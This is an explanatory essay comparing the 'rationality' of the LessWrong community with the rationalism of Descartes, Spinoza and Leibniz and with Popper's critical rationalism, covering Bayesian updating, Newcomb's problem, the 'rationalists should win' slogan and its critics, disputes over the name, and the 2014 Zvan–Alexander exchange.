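# How LessWrong's "rationality" differs from older forms of rationalism

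## What do people on LessWrong mean by "rationality"?

The word "rationalist" has four common uses. Historians of philosophy apply it to Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz, who they say held that reason alone can give substantive knowledge of the world. Karl Popper used the name "critical rationalism" for his view that knowledge grows through attempts to refute theories. Since the nineteenth century, organised opponents of religious authority and superstition have also called themselves rationalists. The newest use refers to the people around LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias in 2009. Its core texts are essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who first published many of them on Overcoming Bias.

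### Accurate beliefs and achieved goals

Yudkowsky's March 2009 essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* gives the forum's central term two meanings. Epistemic rationality is systematically making one's beliefs more accurate. Yudkowsky compares beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. Someone who believes there is a bookcase against a bare wall has a bad map, and will be disappointed when they go to fetch a book. Instrumental rationality is systematically achieving one's values, whatever they are. Most people's values include the welfare of others, so an instrumentally rational person need not be selfish.

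The word "systematically" matters in both definitions because Yudkowsky wants to use "rational" for general claims about which ways of thinking tend to produce true beliefs or good results. He points out that "it's rational to eat vegetables" means no more than "it's useful to eat vegetables". By these definitions, nobody can consistently say that the rational belief is X but the truth is probably Y, because if the evidence favours Y, then Y is the rational belief.

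Philosophers already used the term "instrumental rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Yudkowsky emphasizes results, and he borrows two mathematical standards that experimental psychologists already used to judge people's reasoning.

Those standards are probability theory for beliefs and decision theory for actions. Yudkowsky illustrates the first with a well-known error. People who read a description of a man called Bill sometimes rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz". But every jazz-playing accountant is a jazz player, and in probability theory two claims together are never more probable than either one alone. In standard decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility,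 which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

People cannot do these calculations in full for most real problems, and Yudkowsky says this is why LessWrong is a whole website instead of a page of axioms. Much of the forum's writing is therefore about failings such as bias and self-deception, and about habits that might correct them. Yudkowsky also holds that hunches, perceptions and emotions all carry information, and that the mathematics applies to them as much as to spoken arguments, so he rejects the popular picture of the rational person as Mr. Spock from *Star Trek*.

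### Bayes' theorem

A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' theorem gives the credence that a person should have in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence arrived, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence afterwards. The bottom of the fraction is the total probability of the evidence, found by adding the probability that it turns up with H true to the probability that it turns up with H false. Moving from prior to posterior by this rule is called Bayesian updating.

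Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* works through a medical case. Suppose 1% of the women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of the cancers but also comes out positive for 9.6% of the healthy women. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer?

Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, about 950 also test positive. So of the 1,030 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, or about 7.8%. Most doctors given this problem answer between 70% and 80%, and only around 15% get it right. They tend to mistake the test's detection rate for the answer and forget how rare the disease is. When researchers stated the same problem in numbers of women instead of percentages, 46% of doctors got it right.

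The test result adjusts the prior but doesn't replace it. A positive result raises the woman's chance of cancer from 1% to 7.8%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.2%. If she tested positive again on a second test whose errors were independent of the first's, her chance would rise to about 41%.

In this example the prior comes from counting patients, and Yudkowsky notes that one can check it against the facts like any other belief. People on LessWrong use the same rule when there is nothing to count, such as when they estimate the chance of a nuclear war this century. They can do this because they take a probability to describe a person's state of mind. Putting numbers on one-off events is one of the most distinctive and most disputed parts of LessWrong rationality.

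### Newcomb's problem and "winning"

The forum's best-known slogan, "rationality is systematized winning", comes from a puzzle about decisions. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

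| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and you treat your own choice as evidence of what it predicted. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. By this calculation, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

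The opposing argument is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, you get $1,000 more by taking both. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, not by what it is evidence of.

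In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (January 2008), Yudkowsky argued for taking one box. Causal decision theorists usually say that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky replied that it rewards a choice, whatever the reasoning behind it. The case would be different if the predictor paid only people with a certain gene, or only those who pick an option because it comes last in the alphabet. Here, anyone can get the million by being someone who takes one box. He added that people should never have to envy someone else's mere choice, because they could have made the same choice themselves.

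Yudkowsky concluded that "rational agents should WIN", and that they should abandon any way of thinking that predictably loses. He included his own favourite method, Bayesian reasoning, if it ever did systematically worse than some alternative purely because of the decisions it recommended. Readers took the phrase "rationalists should win" as a promise that anyone who adopted the label would succeed in life, so in April 2009 he offered "systematized winning" as one of several replacements.

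The argument has not persuaded most specialists. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown posted on LessWrong. Causal decision theorists answer the charge that they end up poor by saying that taking both boxes is still the better act once the boxes are filled, even if it would be wise to turn yourself into a one-boxer before the predictor examines you. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, gives the example of a two-boxer called Rachel. She wishes she had been offered what the one-boxer was offered, but that doesn't commit her to approving of the one-boxer's choice.

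Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) may give the clearest account of where the two sides disagree. Greene treats the problem as an experiment. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the decision theory a person follows and lets the predictor respond to it, people with a one-boxing theory tend to get a million dollars and the others tend to get a thousand. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and Yudkowsky's slogan presupposes that the question about theories is the one that matters.

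Greene also shows that treating one's choice as evidence does not always lead to riches. In one variant, both boxes are transparent, so you can see whether the million is there before you choose. Your choice then tells you nothing new, and a person who reasons from evidence takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist does. Both reasoners tend to end up poor. Winning in this version requires a theory that recommends leaving the visible $1,000 behind. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of a later paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats leaving the money as a mistake. It grants that most people who take one box get a million, but holds that taking both is still the rational choice.

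### Objections to the slogan

When Yudkowsky drew this motto from Newcomb's problem in 2009, several LessWrong members replied that rational people can lose. A gambler who puts a fortune on number 12 at roulette and wins has still made a bad bet. On this view, a rational agent maximises expected success, given what it knows, and actual success also depends on luck. Yudkowsky answered that an agent who cared only about its expectations could satisfy itself by deciding to believe that its lottery ticket was going to win. The point of calculating expected success is to achieve actual success. Both sides are partly right, because one win proves little about whether a choice was rational, and an expectation is only as good as the beliefs behind it.

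Jesse Clifton and a co-author, in *Winning isn't enough* (2024), make a deeper objection. They grant that everyone wants to win, and deny that this tells anyone which rules of reasoning to follow. They go through four things that "winning" might mean:

- **Avoiding plans that are certain to leave you worse off than another plan would.** The standard arguments for Bayesian reasoning rest on this idea. But they show only that your behaviour must look as if you had some set of probabilities, and they don't tell you which. Someone who uses ranges of probability in place of single numbers can avoid sure losses too.
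- **Doing well in the long run.** The mathematical results here assume that you can go on trying different strategies indefinitely. Some mistakes allow no second attempt.
- **Using what has worked before.** A good record counts only if whatever produced it is still at work. Gut feeling may be a decent guide to other people's characters and a poor one to the stock market, and you need some prior view of how the world works to tell those cases apart.
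- **Recommending what already seems sensible.** Intuitions about which acts turn out well can guide your reasoning. But if consequences are what matter, a rule does not become rational just because it recommends the behaviour you already favoured.

So, they conclude, people also need principles that they accept without proof that they work, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. One reader objected that such principles are practical, because we would drop them if they kept leading us astray. Yudkowsky himself has pointed out that this reply is circular. The razor's past success fits the hypothesis that it will keep working and the hypothesis that it will now stop equally well, and we need Occam's razor to prefer the first.

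This objection is strongest against the idea that winning can settle every dispute about method. Newcomb's problem specifies the payoffs, so one can at least compare how much money each choice earns. In real life the payoffs aren't given, and a person has to form beliefs about the outcomes before they can say which method is likely to win.

A more practical worry is that the slogan misleads people who try to live by it. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, a later LessWrong post, says the slogan was reasonably aimed at people who performed rituals of logic at the expense of their real goals. In use, however, it tends to get shortened to "rationality is winning", and then any useful trick counts as rationality. Often the best way to succeed is to copy the neighbours and work hard, while learning to sift good advice from bad can take years and may never be worth the effort. General success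 in life is also a slow and noisy signal, so people who use it to judge their thinking will have trouble telling whether they are improving. The post proposes defining rationality more narrowly, as the study and practice of ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions. That is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2009, before the slogan, and it allows that studying rationality may be a bad use of some people's time.

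In December 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have chosen more technical words if he had foreseen how widely the phrase would be repeated without its context. He meant that a person's success so far is "a sanity check" on how rational they can claim to have been, and that anyone who finds that the winning strategy is not the "rational" one should re-examine both their reasoning and what they mean by the word. This is a much weaker claim than the slogan, because failure counts against a claim to be rational but success doesn't prove it.

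### The dispute over the name

In his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky declined to argue about the word "rationality". He invited readers to replace it with the made-up word "foozality" and see whether anything was lost. Others on the forum have cared more about the word, mainly because of its older meanings.

In early 2011 Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, asked LessWrong members to say "rationality" instead of "rationalism", because he thought the ending "-ism" made a set of skills sound like an ideology. Most already did. He counted 3,720 search results on the site for "rationality" and 251 for "rationalism". He saw no such problem with "rationalist" (1,210 results), which he compared to "scientist". One reply objected that although a physicist is someone who practises physics, most outsiders would take a rationalist to be someone who subscribes to rationalism.

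In March of the same year, *Can we stop using the word “rationalism”?* listed five things that people meant by it:

1. learning about the world through reason and experiment, without intuition
2. learning about it through reason and intuition, without experiment
3. learning about it by correcting for cognitive biases and using probability theory
4. being good at believing true things
5. being good at doing good things

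Philosophers usually mean the second, which is nearly the opposite of what LessWrong stands for. The post mentions a friend who hated rationalism "with a passion", though it is unclear which of the five he hated. It suggests "sensibilism" as a replacement name, largely because nobody else was using it. The replies soon turned to whether LessWrong was arrogant or at risk of becoming a cult, and "sensibilism" did not catch on.

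The next proposal, *should we stop using the term rationalist*, appeared in 2020. By then, as one commenter pointed out, "rationalist" could mean either a person who practises certain methods of seeking the truth or a member of a particular social circle. The post argued that the term sounded conceited, that it already belonged to an older and better-known group, that it left out the community's other interests, such as artificial intelligence, and that members no longer agreed on its meaning. It suggested "aspirationalist", or else splitting the community into "LessWrongers", "effective altruists" (people who try to do good as efficiently as possible) and readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. Commenters objected to each suggestion. "Effective altruist" was the name of a separate group that not everyone had joined, and "LessWronger" would mean nothing to outsiders. One person who rather liked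 "aspirationalist" pointed out that it would soon be shortened to "Aspie Rat". Readers voted the post down.

Some members had for years used the more modest variant "aspiring rationalist", but it also had problems. It was long, and one of them remarked that people who play the guitar don't call themselves aspiring guitarists.

Two more attempts followed in 2021. *Let’s Rename Ourselves The “Metacognitive Movement”* argued for a word that refers to thinking about thinking, has an academic literature, and isn't shared with a seventeenth-century movement. The main objection was that thinking about thinking is only a tool. If people sometimes turned out to do better by reflecting less, a group named after reflection would find that hard to admit, whereas "rationality" at least refers to the goals of truth and success. The existing name had also become known, and the post conceded that most of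 the people its readers talked to probably associated "rationalist movement" with LessWrong more readily than with Descartes. After reading the comments, the proposer came to think that members liked "rationality" partly because it sounds assertive.

That August, *what should rationalists call themselves* collected alternative names and included "rationalist" so that people could vote for no change. One reader asked what the current name failed to do and why another self-chosen label should work any better. Commenters on the 2020 proposal had already predicted that most outsiders would keep saying "the rationalists", whatever members called themselves.

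## How does it differ from the rationalism of Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz?

The rationalists of philosophy textbooks are René Descartes (1596–1650), Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). Historians usually contrast their position, early modern rationalism, with empiricism, the view that knowledge of the world comes from experience. Philosophers call a claim a priori if someone can know it without evidence from experience. Many empiricists accept that arithmetic is a priori, but Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz thought that reason could also establish the existence of God and the basic nature of things.

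### What each of them held

Descartes thought that people reason by intuition and deduction. He used "intuition" to mean the grasp that a clear and attentive mind has of something too plain to doubt, such as that a triangle has three sides. Deduction links such insights into a chain. One of his examples is that 2 + 2 equals 3 + 1. You see that 2 and 2 make 4, that 3 and 1 make 4, and that the conclusion has to follow.

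Descartes also held that the mind has innate ideas, such as those of God, mind, body and the triangle, which come from its own nature and not from the senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Early Modern Rationalism* (2026), he did not think that people are always aware of these ideas. They have to uncover them by thinking, an experience he compared to remembering. He thought that the senses mainly show us what is good or bad for us, and that we misuse them when we make them our main source of knowledge.

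Spinoza set out his *Ethics* (1677) like a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. An early proposition is that if two things have nothing in common, one cannot be the cause of the other. The proof needs only two axioms:

- Knowledge of an effect depends on, and involves, knowledge of its cause.
- If two things have nothing in common, you cannot understand one by means of the other.

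Spinoza argues that if two things have nothing in common, one cannot be understood through the other. He also holds that knowing an effect involves knowing its cause, so things with nothing in common cannot cause each other. He goes on to argue that no substance can produce another, and eventually that only one substance exists, which he calls God or Nature.

None of the steps in this proof is an observation, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has to dispute the axioms. The axiom about causes looks like the weaker of the two, because people could recognise malaria for centuries without knowing its cause. Spinoza would have answered that they had only a confused idea of the disease, because he thought a fully adequate idea of a thing requires an adequate idea of its cause.

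Leibniz distinguished truths of reason from truths of fact. Denying a truth of reason, such as a theorem of geometry, leads to a contradiction. Someone who denies a truth of fact, such as that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, is wrong but does not contradict himself. Leibniz thought people could prove any truth of reason in a finite number of steps by analysing its terms, but that the analysis of a truth of fact never ends and only God knows such truths in full.

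Under Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, every truth, including a truth of fact, has a reason why it is so and not otherwise. He thought this world exists because God chose it as the best of infinitely many possible worlds, the one with the greatest variety from the fewest laws. Leibniz also hoped for a symbolic language in which mistakes in reasoning would show up as mistakes in arithmetic. Two philosophers who disagreed could then say "Let us calculate" and settle the dispute with pen and paper.

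### Working scientists with a later label

Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz all studied the natural world. Descartes did important work in optics and dissected animals. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he explained that his principles were so general that he could usually derive an effect from them in several ways, so he needed experiments to find out which was right. Spinoza ground lenses for a living and did chemical experiments in response to Robert Boyle's work on saltpetre. Leibniz, who invented calculus independently of Newton, wrote about geology and fossils.

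Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz did not call themselves rationalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by the historian Alberto Vanzo, traces the division into rationalists and empiricists to followers of Immanuel Kant, who found it useful because it let them present Kant's philosophy as the culmination of everything before it. The division has survived partly because it is easy to teach, but it fits many of the philosophers badly. For example, Robert Desgabets, a follower of Descartes, rejected innate ideas and held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses.

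The encyclopedia therefore uses "rationalism" as a convenient label for philosophers who resemble one another, each of whom holds at least one of four commitments. These are ranking reason above the senses, believing in innate knowledge, giving a role to knowledge that is certain, and believing that reality has a rational and necessary order that human reason can grasp.

### Where knowledge of the world comes from

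LessWrong rationality is on the empiricist side here. Yudkowsky holds that a belief, even one about arithmetic, can be accurate only by luck unless some process has connected the believer's brain to the facts, as light connects an eye to what it sees.

In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* (September 2007), Yudkowsky answered a reader who had called his own belief in 2 + 2 = 4 unconditional. Yudkowsky imagined putting two earplugs down beside two others one morning and seeing three. If he also got three when he pictured the sum in his head, and his calculator and everyone else agreed, he would conclude that his memory of 2 + 2 = 4 was faulty. Observation, mental pictures and other people's agreement also convince him now that the answer is 4. A person's belief in 2 + 2 = 4 therefore depends on evidence, though the fact itself may hold unconditionally and Yudkowsky did not suggest that the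 answer might really be 3.

The next month, in *A Priori*, Yudkowsky argued that calling a belief "a priori" does not explain why anyone should expect it to be true. If the brain could produce accurate beliefs without looking at anything, a thirsty hunter-gatherer could find water that way, and it would be hard to see why eyes evolved. He says that when you work out by pure thought that 1 + 1 = 2, you are in effect observing your own brain, and that you could learn the same thing by watching the neurons of somebody else doing the sum.

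A defender of a priori knowledge has two good replies. One is that the earplugs example shows only that experience could overturn a belief in arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* notes, philosophers disagree about whether experience can defeat an a priori justification, and a defender who believes that it can has no reason to reject the example. The other reply comes from Leibniz, who held that the senses prompt us to think of necessary truths but cannot prove them. Counting apples teaches you only about the apples you have counted. Yudkowsky's account may explain how a brain becomes reliable at sums, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that a sum must come out the same everywhere. An observer would also already need some arithmetic to recognise that the neurons were adding.

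The disagreement is much wider outside mathematics. Leibniz thought one could prove God's existence by analysing the concept of God. On Yudkowsky's account this proof fails, because analysing a concept gives evidence only about the concept.

### Certainty or degrees of belief

Descartes recognised two kinds of certainty. A person can be "morally" certain that he has a body or that there are stars, meaning certain enough for ordinary life. Absolute certainty requires that the thing could not be other than we judge it to be, and only this gives knowledge in the full sense. Spinoza held that anyone who has a true idea is at the same time certain that it is true.

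Yudkowsky denies that anyone should ever be absolutely certain. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, he rewrites credences on a scale that engineers use for loudness. First divide the probability P that a claim is true by the probability that it is false, to get the odds. Then take the logarithm:

log odds in decibels = 10 × log₁₀[P / (1 − P)]

On this scale, updating by Bayes' theorem becomes addition. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which brings the claim to −20 decibels, or a probability of about 1%.

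| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 decibels |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | about 40 decibels |
| 99.999% | 99,999 to 1 | about 50 decibels |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

No finite amount of evidence could take a person from 99.999% certainty to 100%, because the two are infinitely far apart in decibels, even though they look almost the same as percentages.

When readers brought up Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", Yudkowsky replied that the argument relied on too many confusing concepts to deserve a probability anywhere near 1. He was more confident that angular momentum is conserved than that "the universe exists" was a clear statement at all.

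Yudkowsky acknowledged two problems with his proposal. Mathematicians would have to find new proofs for theorems that assume the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to exactly 1. He also had trouble with the probability of a claim given that same claim, which seems to have to be 1. He preferred to treat this as a rule of reasoning rather than a belief held with certainty. That seems reasonable, but it means his system still has rules that are not assigned a credence.

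### What makes reason trustworthy

Descartes trusted reason because God had given it to us and God is no deceiver. Critics at the time pointed out that this looked circular, since he had used his reason to prove that God exists. Yudkowsky judges reasoning by its results. He compares the brain to an engine, built by natural selection, that may or may not produce accurate beliefs. As noted in the discussion of "winning," he would give up even Bayesian reasoning if it predictably did worse than an alternative.

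But you have to reason about a method's record to find out whether it works, so the reasoning is circular here too. Yudkowsky accepts the circularity in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He can still question Occam's razor, or his own brain, but only by using the brain and methods he already has. Descartes needed to escape the circle because he wanted certainty, but it is less of a problem for someone who expects only to correct some errors.

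The two traditions also differ on the practical role of reason. For Spinoza, freedom and virtue consist in acting under the guidance of reason, so reason helps determine what people should want. Instrumental rationality means taking a person's values as given and looking for the best way to achieve them.

### Zvan and Alexander

These differences became the subject of a public quarrel in November 2014, when the atheist blogger Stephanie Zvan published *Why I Am Not a Rationalist* on Almost Diamonds. She wrote that she rejected the label because she was an empiricist, and that she saw no value in "logical" arguments that rested on intuition and common sense instead of data. Since atheists rejected theology for its lack of evidence, she could not understand why so many of them praised rationalism.

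Zvan, who had taught critical thinking and had nothing against logic, objected that rationalists treated good thinking as the main thing, when even a perfect reasoner will reach bad conclusions from bad information. She argued that science advances because scholars build on one another's work, whereas rationalists try to improve one mind at a time. Too many of them "think but they don't study", she wrote, and then theorise about society from introductory college classes and pop culture. Knowing about cognitive biases ought to make people humbler, but it often seemed to her to make them arrogant. She thought an empirical approach helps people remember that experts matter.

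Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied to Zvan in *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes*. He compared Zvan to someone who objects to the libertarian politician Ron Paul because "libertarian" in metaphysics means a person who believes in free will. He wrote that the rationalism of Descartes and that of Yudkowsky "share a name, nothing more". He added that Zvan was wrong even about Descartes, who had cut into the heart of a living dog and put his finger inside to feel it beat. He also pointed out that Leibniz had founded scientific societies and called for an international database of scientific findings.

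For LessWrong's own views, Alexander cited Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" (2006), which he called the movement's founding document. Its sixth virtue is empiricism, its eighth humility and its eleventh scholarship. One passage compares forming beliefs to mapping a city, which requires walking the streets and can't be done from a bedroom with closed eyes. Alexander concluded that Zvan was criticising the movement for lacking a philosophy it already held.

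He anticipated the objection that movements often ignore their founding texts, and offered evidence that this one did not. Members bet money on their beliefs and kept records of their predictions. The writer Gwern tested drugs on himself and analysed how they affected his sleep and mood. More than 1,500 people had filled in the community survey, and a fifth of those over 35 had doctorates.

The first commenter on the post suggested that Zvan might be criticizing the values rationalists act on rather than the ones they proclaim, especially about humility. Another reader liked the founding ideas but found that rationalists made sweeping statements very confidently. A third, an aspiring philosopher, complained that Yudkowsky dismissed whole areas of philosophy in short blog posts.

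This rejoinder is good, because Alexander's examples of empiricism are real practices, though he admits that Gwern is an extreme case. His evidence for humility is weaker. He points out that 41 LessWrong posts are tagged "overconfidence", but people can write a lot about overconfidence and still be overconfident. Zvan names no rationalist and examines none of the bad arguments she mentions, so neither post is much evidence about the typical member.

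Alexander is right that the comparison with theology fits LessWrong badly. But Zvan had already written that the modern movement talks more about collecting evidence than "classical rationalism" did. She also complained that its members don't study, and that criticism does not depend on any link to Descartes.

### Where the two rationalisms overlap

"Nothing more" is too strong, as Alexander helps to show later in his own post when he asks why empiricism is not enough. A stubborn creationist might accept evolution only after watching three billion years of it from a time machine. Alexander could accept it after reading a few good textbooks, and Darwin worked it out from finches and other observations. Alexander says that access to data does not explain the difference between these people. He would trust a rational person who knew one study over an irrational person who knew fifty.

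Yudkowsky has criticized empiricism that distrusts theory just as strongly. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, he invents a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme who tells people to ignore abstract predictions and look at the record, in which every investor has got back 144% after two years. The record is accurate, but one has to reason about where the money comes from to see that the payments will stop.

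Leibniz is the closest of the three to LessWrong. In his *New Essays on Human Understanding* he called for a new kind of logic that would deal with degrees of probability. As a law student he had already used numbers to represent legal rights, with 0 for no right, 1 for an absolute right and a fraction for a right that depended on something uncertain. The "Twelve Virtues" sets a similar ideal, that each piece of evidence should shift your beliefs by exactly the right amount, and says you must study probability theory to find that amount. Unlike Yudkowsky, who wants to use probability for everything, Leibniz wanted it only for questions that people could not settle by proof.

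Probability theory is hard to describe as something people learned from observation. Yudkowsky defends it partly by citing Cox's theorem, which shows that any way of measuring uncertainty that meets certain reasonable-sounding conditions is equivalent to using probabilities. Like Spinoza's proof, this is an argument from axioms. The important difference is that Cox's theorem is about how people's beliefs should fit together, while Spinoza's proof is about what can cause what.

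A person who updates by Bayes' theorem also needs a prior. A prior can come from earlier evidence, but the first one cannot. Yudkowsky's ideal for choosing the first prior is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that no real computer could carry out. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and gives a program that is L bits long a starting weight of 2^(−L). A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The procedure then updates all the hypotheses on the evidence.

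This preference for simplicity comes before any data, and it helps only if the world is fairly simple. Leibniz thought the world was simple because God had chosen the one with the fewest laws for its variety. Yudkowsky agrees that the universe is orderly and has short explanations, but says he does not know why. So he relies on something like the fourth commitment in the encyclopedia's list, though he treats it as a fact about our universe rather than a necessity.

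The preference for simplicity matters most when no experiment can decide between theories. One of Alexander's readers had given up on Yudkowsky's essays after finding him sure that one interpretation of quantum mechanics was correct, although all the interpretations predict the same results. Another reader replied that a theory of undetectable gnomes who push things around could predict the same results as general relativity, and nobody takes it seriously. Simplicity is a good reason to dismiss the gnomes, but it is much harder to say which interpretation of quantum mechanics is the simplest.

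### How much could a perfect reasoner infer?

Yudkowsky sounds most like an early modern rationalist when he writes about how little evidence a very good reasoner would need. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led a test of general relativity during a solar eclipse. Asked what he would do if the results contradicted his theory, Einstein said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein’s Arrogance* (September 2007), Yudkowsky argues that Einstein's answer was less foolish than it sounds.

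Suppose there are 100 million possible theories. One bit of evidence can cut the candidates in half, so it takes about 27 bits to single out the right one. A test with a one-in-a-million chance of passing a false theory supplies about 20 bits, which would leave around a hundred candidates. Einstein must therefore have had a great deal of evidence before he could think of the right equations. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to think of them but not enough to be confident in them.

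The conclusion resembles Descartes's, but the argument is empiricist, because Einstein's confidence is supposed to come from observations he already had. The argument's weakness is that we remember Einstein because he was right. Most theorists who feel sure of a new theory turn out to be wrong, and some who were right may have been lucky. Einstein himself published a version of his theory with the wrong equations in 1913 and replaced them in 1915.

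*That Alien Message* (May 2008) goes further. Yudkowsky imagines a world much like ours where the average IQ is 140 and the stars start to flicker, sending one bit per second. The signal stops after about six weeks and four million bits. Scientists work out that it may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and supports this theory over its main rival, and a third forces them to revise their laws of motion. By the time the aliens try to teach the humans the word for "rock", the humans are far ahead.

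Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, as a serious hypothesis though perhaps not the leading one. He accepts that evidence limits how much any mind can infer, but thinks the limit is far above anything people have achieved. The limit exists because each additional bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability.

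In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist objected that Yudkowsky's passage is "wrong, or at least misleading". General relativity changes the predicted fall of an apple by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The footage would fit Newton's theory equally well, so by Bayes' theorem the three frames would not change the odds between the two theories. The superintelligence might well think of relativity, but any reason to take it seriously would have to come from its prior.

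## How does it differ from Popper's critical rationalism?

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought that the textbook rationalists and empiricists had both made the mistake of looking for a source of knowledge that people could rely on. The rationalists chose reason, and the empiricists chose observation. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper argued that neither is such a source, and described himself as "both an empiricist and a rationalist of sorts".

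In chapter 24 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper used "rationalism" as the opposite of irrationalism, to mean a readiness to listen to criticism and learn from experience. *Rationalism and Pseudo-rationalism according to Karl Popper* (2014), a post on the blog Economic Sociology & Political Economy, reprints a passage where he contrasts this "true rationalism", which he credits to Socrates, with Plato's "pseudo-rationalism". A pseudo-rationalist believes in his own superior gifts or in an infallible method, and forgets how much he owes to other people.

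Most people on LessWrong would agree with all of that, but they also think evidence can make a theory more probable. Popper denied that anything can justify a theory or make it probable.

### Theories without justification

Popper started from David Hume's problem of induction. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim. Popper concluded that scientists should propose theories, test them as severely as they can, and drop the ones that fail. A theory that passes its tests has only survived so far.

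David Miller, a philosopher and former research assistant of Popper's, defends an uncompromising version of this. In *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007), he rejects "good reasons" and "positive evidence" as well as proof. He thinks scientists should use observation reports because they are easy to check and replace, not because they are certain. He also thinks a critical rationalist who is asked "Why do you think that?" should reply "What is wrong with thinking that?"

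Popper also wanted theories to be bold, which brought him into conflict with probability. The reason is the rule that the jazz-playing accountant illustrated:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Popper wrote of science that "we do not aim at high probability" (quoted in Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026, *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*). His reason was that anyone who wanted only probable beliefs could get them by claiming very little. For example, "it will rain in Oxford tomorrow between three and four" is more specific than "it will rain in Oxford tomorrow", so it is easier to refute and cannot be more probable.

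Yudkowsky can accept Popper's remark, because LessWrong aims for accurate credences, not high ones. A theory that makes a precise prediction gains more credence when the prediction comes true than a vague theory does.

The main disagreement is over simplicity. Solomonoff induction, Yudkowsky's ideal, gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability before any evidence is considered, while Popper held that simpler theories are less probable because they rule out more. Every circle is an ellipse, so "the planets move in circles" cannot be more probable than "the planets move in ellipses". Bayesians answer that the circle should be compared with the ellipses that are not circles. Those hypotheses are mutually exclusive, so giving the circle the higher probability is consistent with probability theory.

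### A faith in reason

Popper had to explain why anyone should be a rationalist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the older view he rejected, "comprehensive" rationalism, as the rule that people should accept only what reason or experience can prove. Nobody can prove that rule, so it fails its own test. Popper added that arguments work only on people who are already willing to listen. He concluded that a rationalist has to begin with an "irrational faith in reason".

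His follower William Bartley objected in 1962 that Popper had conceded too much. The faith is irrational only if being rational means having a proof. If it means being open to criticism, as Popper said, a person can rationally hold critical rationalism by keeping it open to criticism too. Popper replied that Bartley had merely improved his wording, and Bartley later called Popper a fideist, someone who rests his position on faith. Agassi (2012), in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, thinks Bartley's criticism was plainly correct and that Popper should have said so. Miller, in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, attributes the word "irrational" to a lingering attachment to justification.

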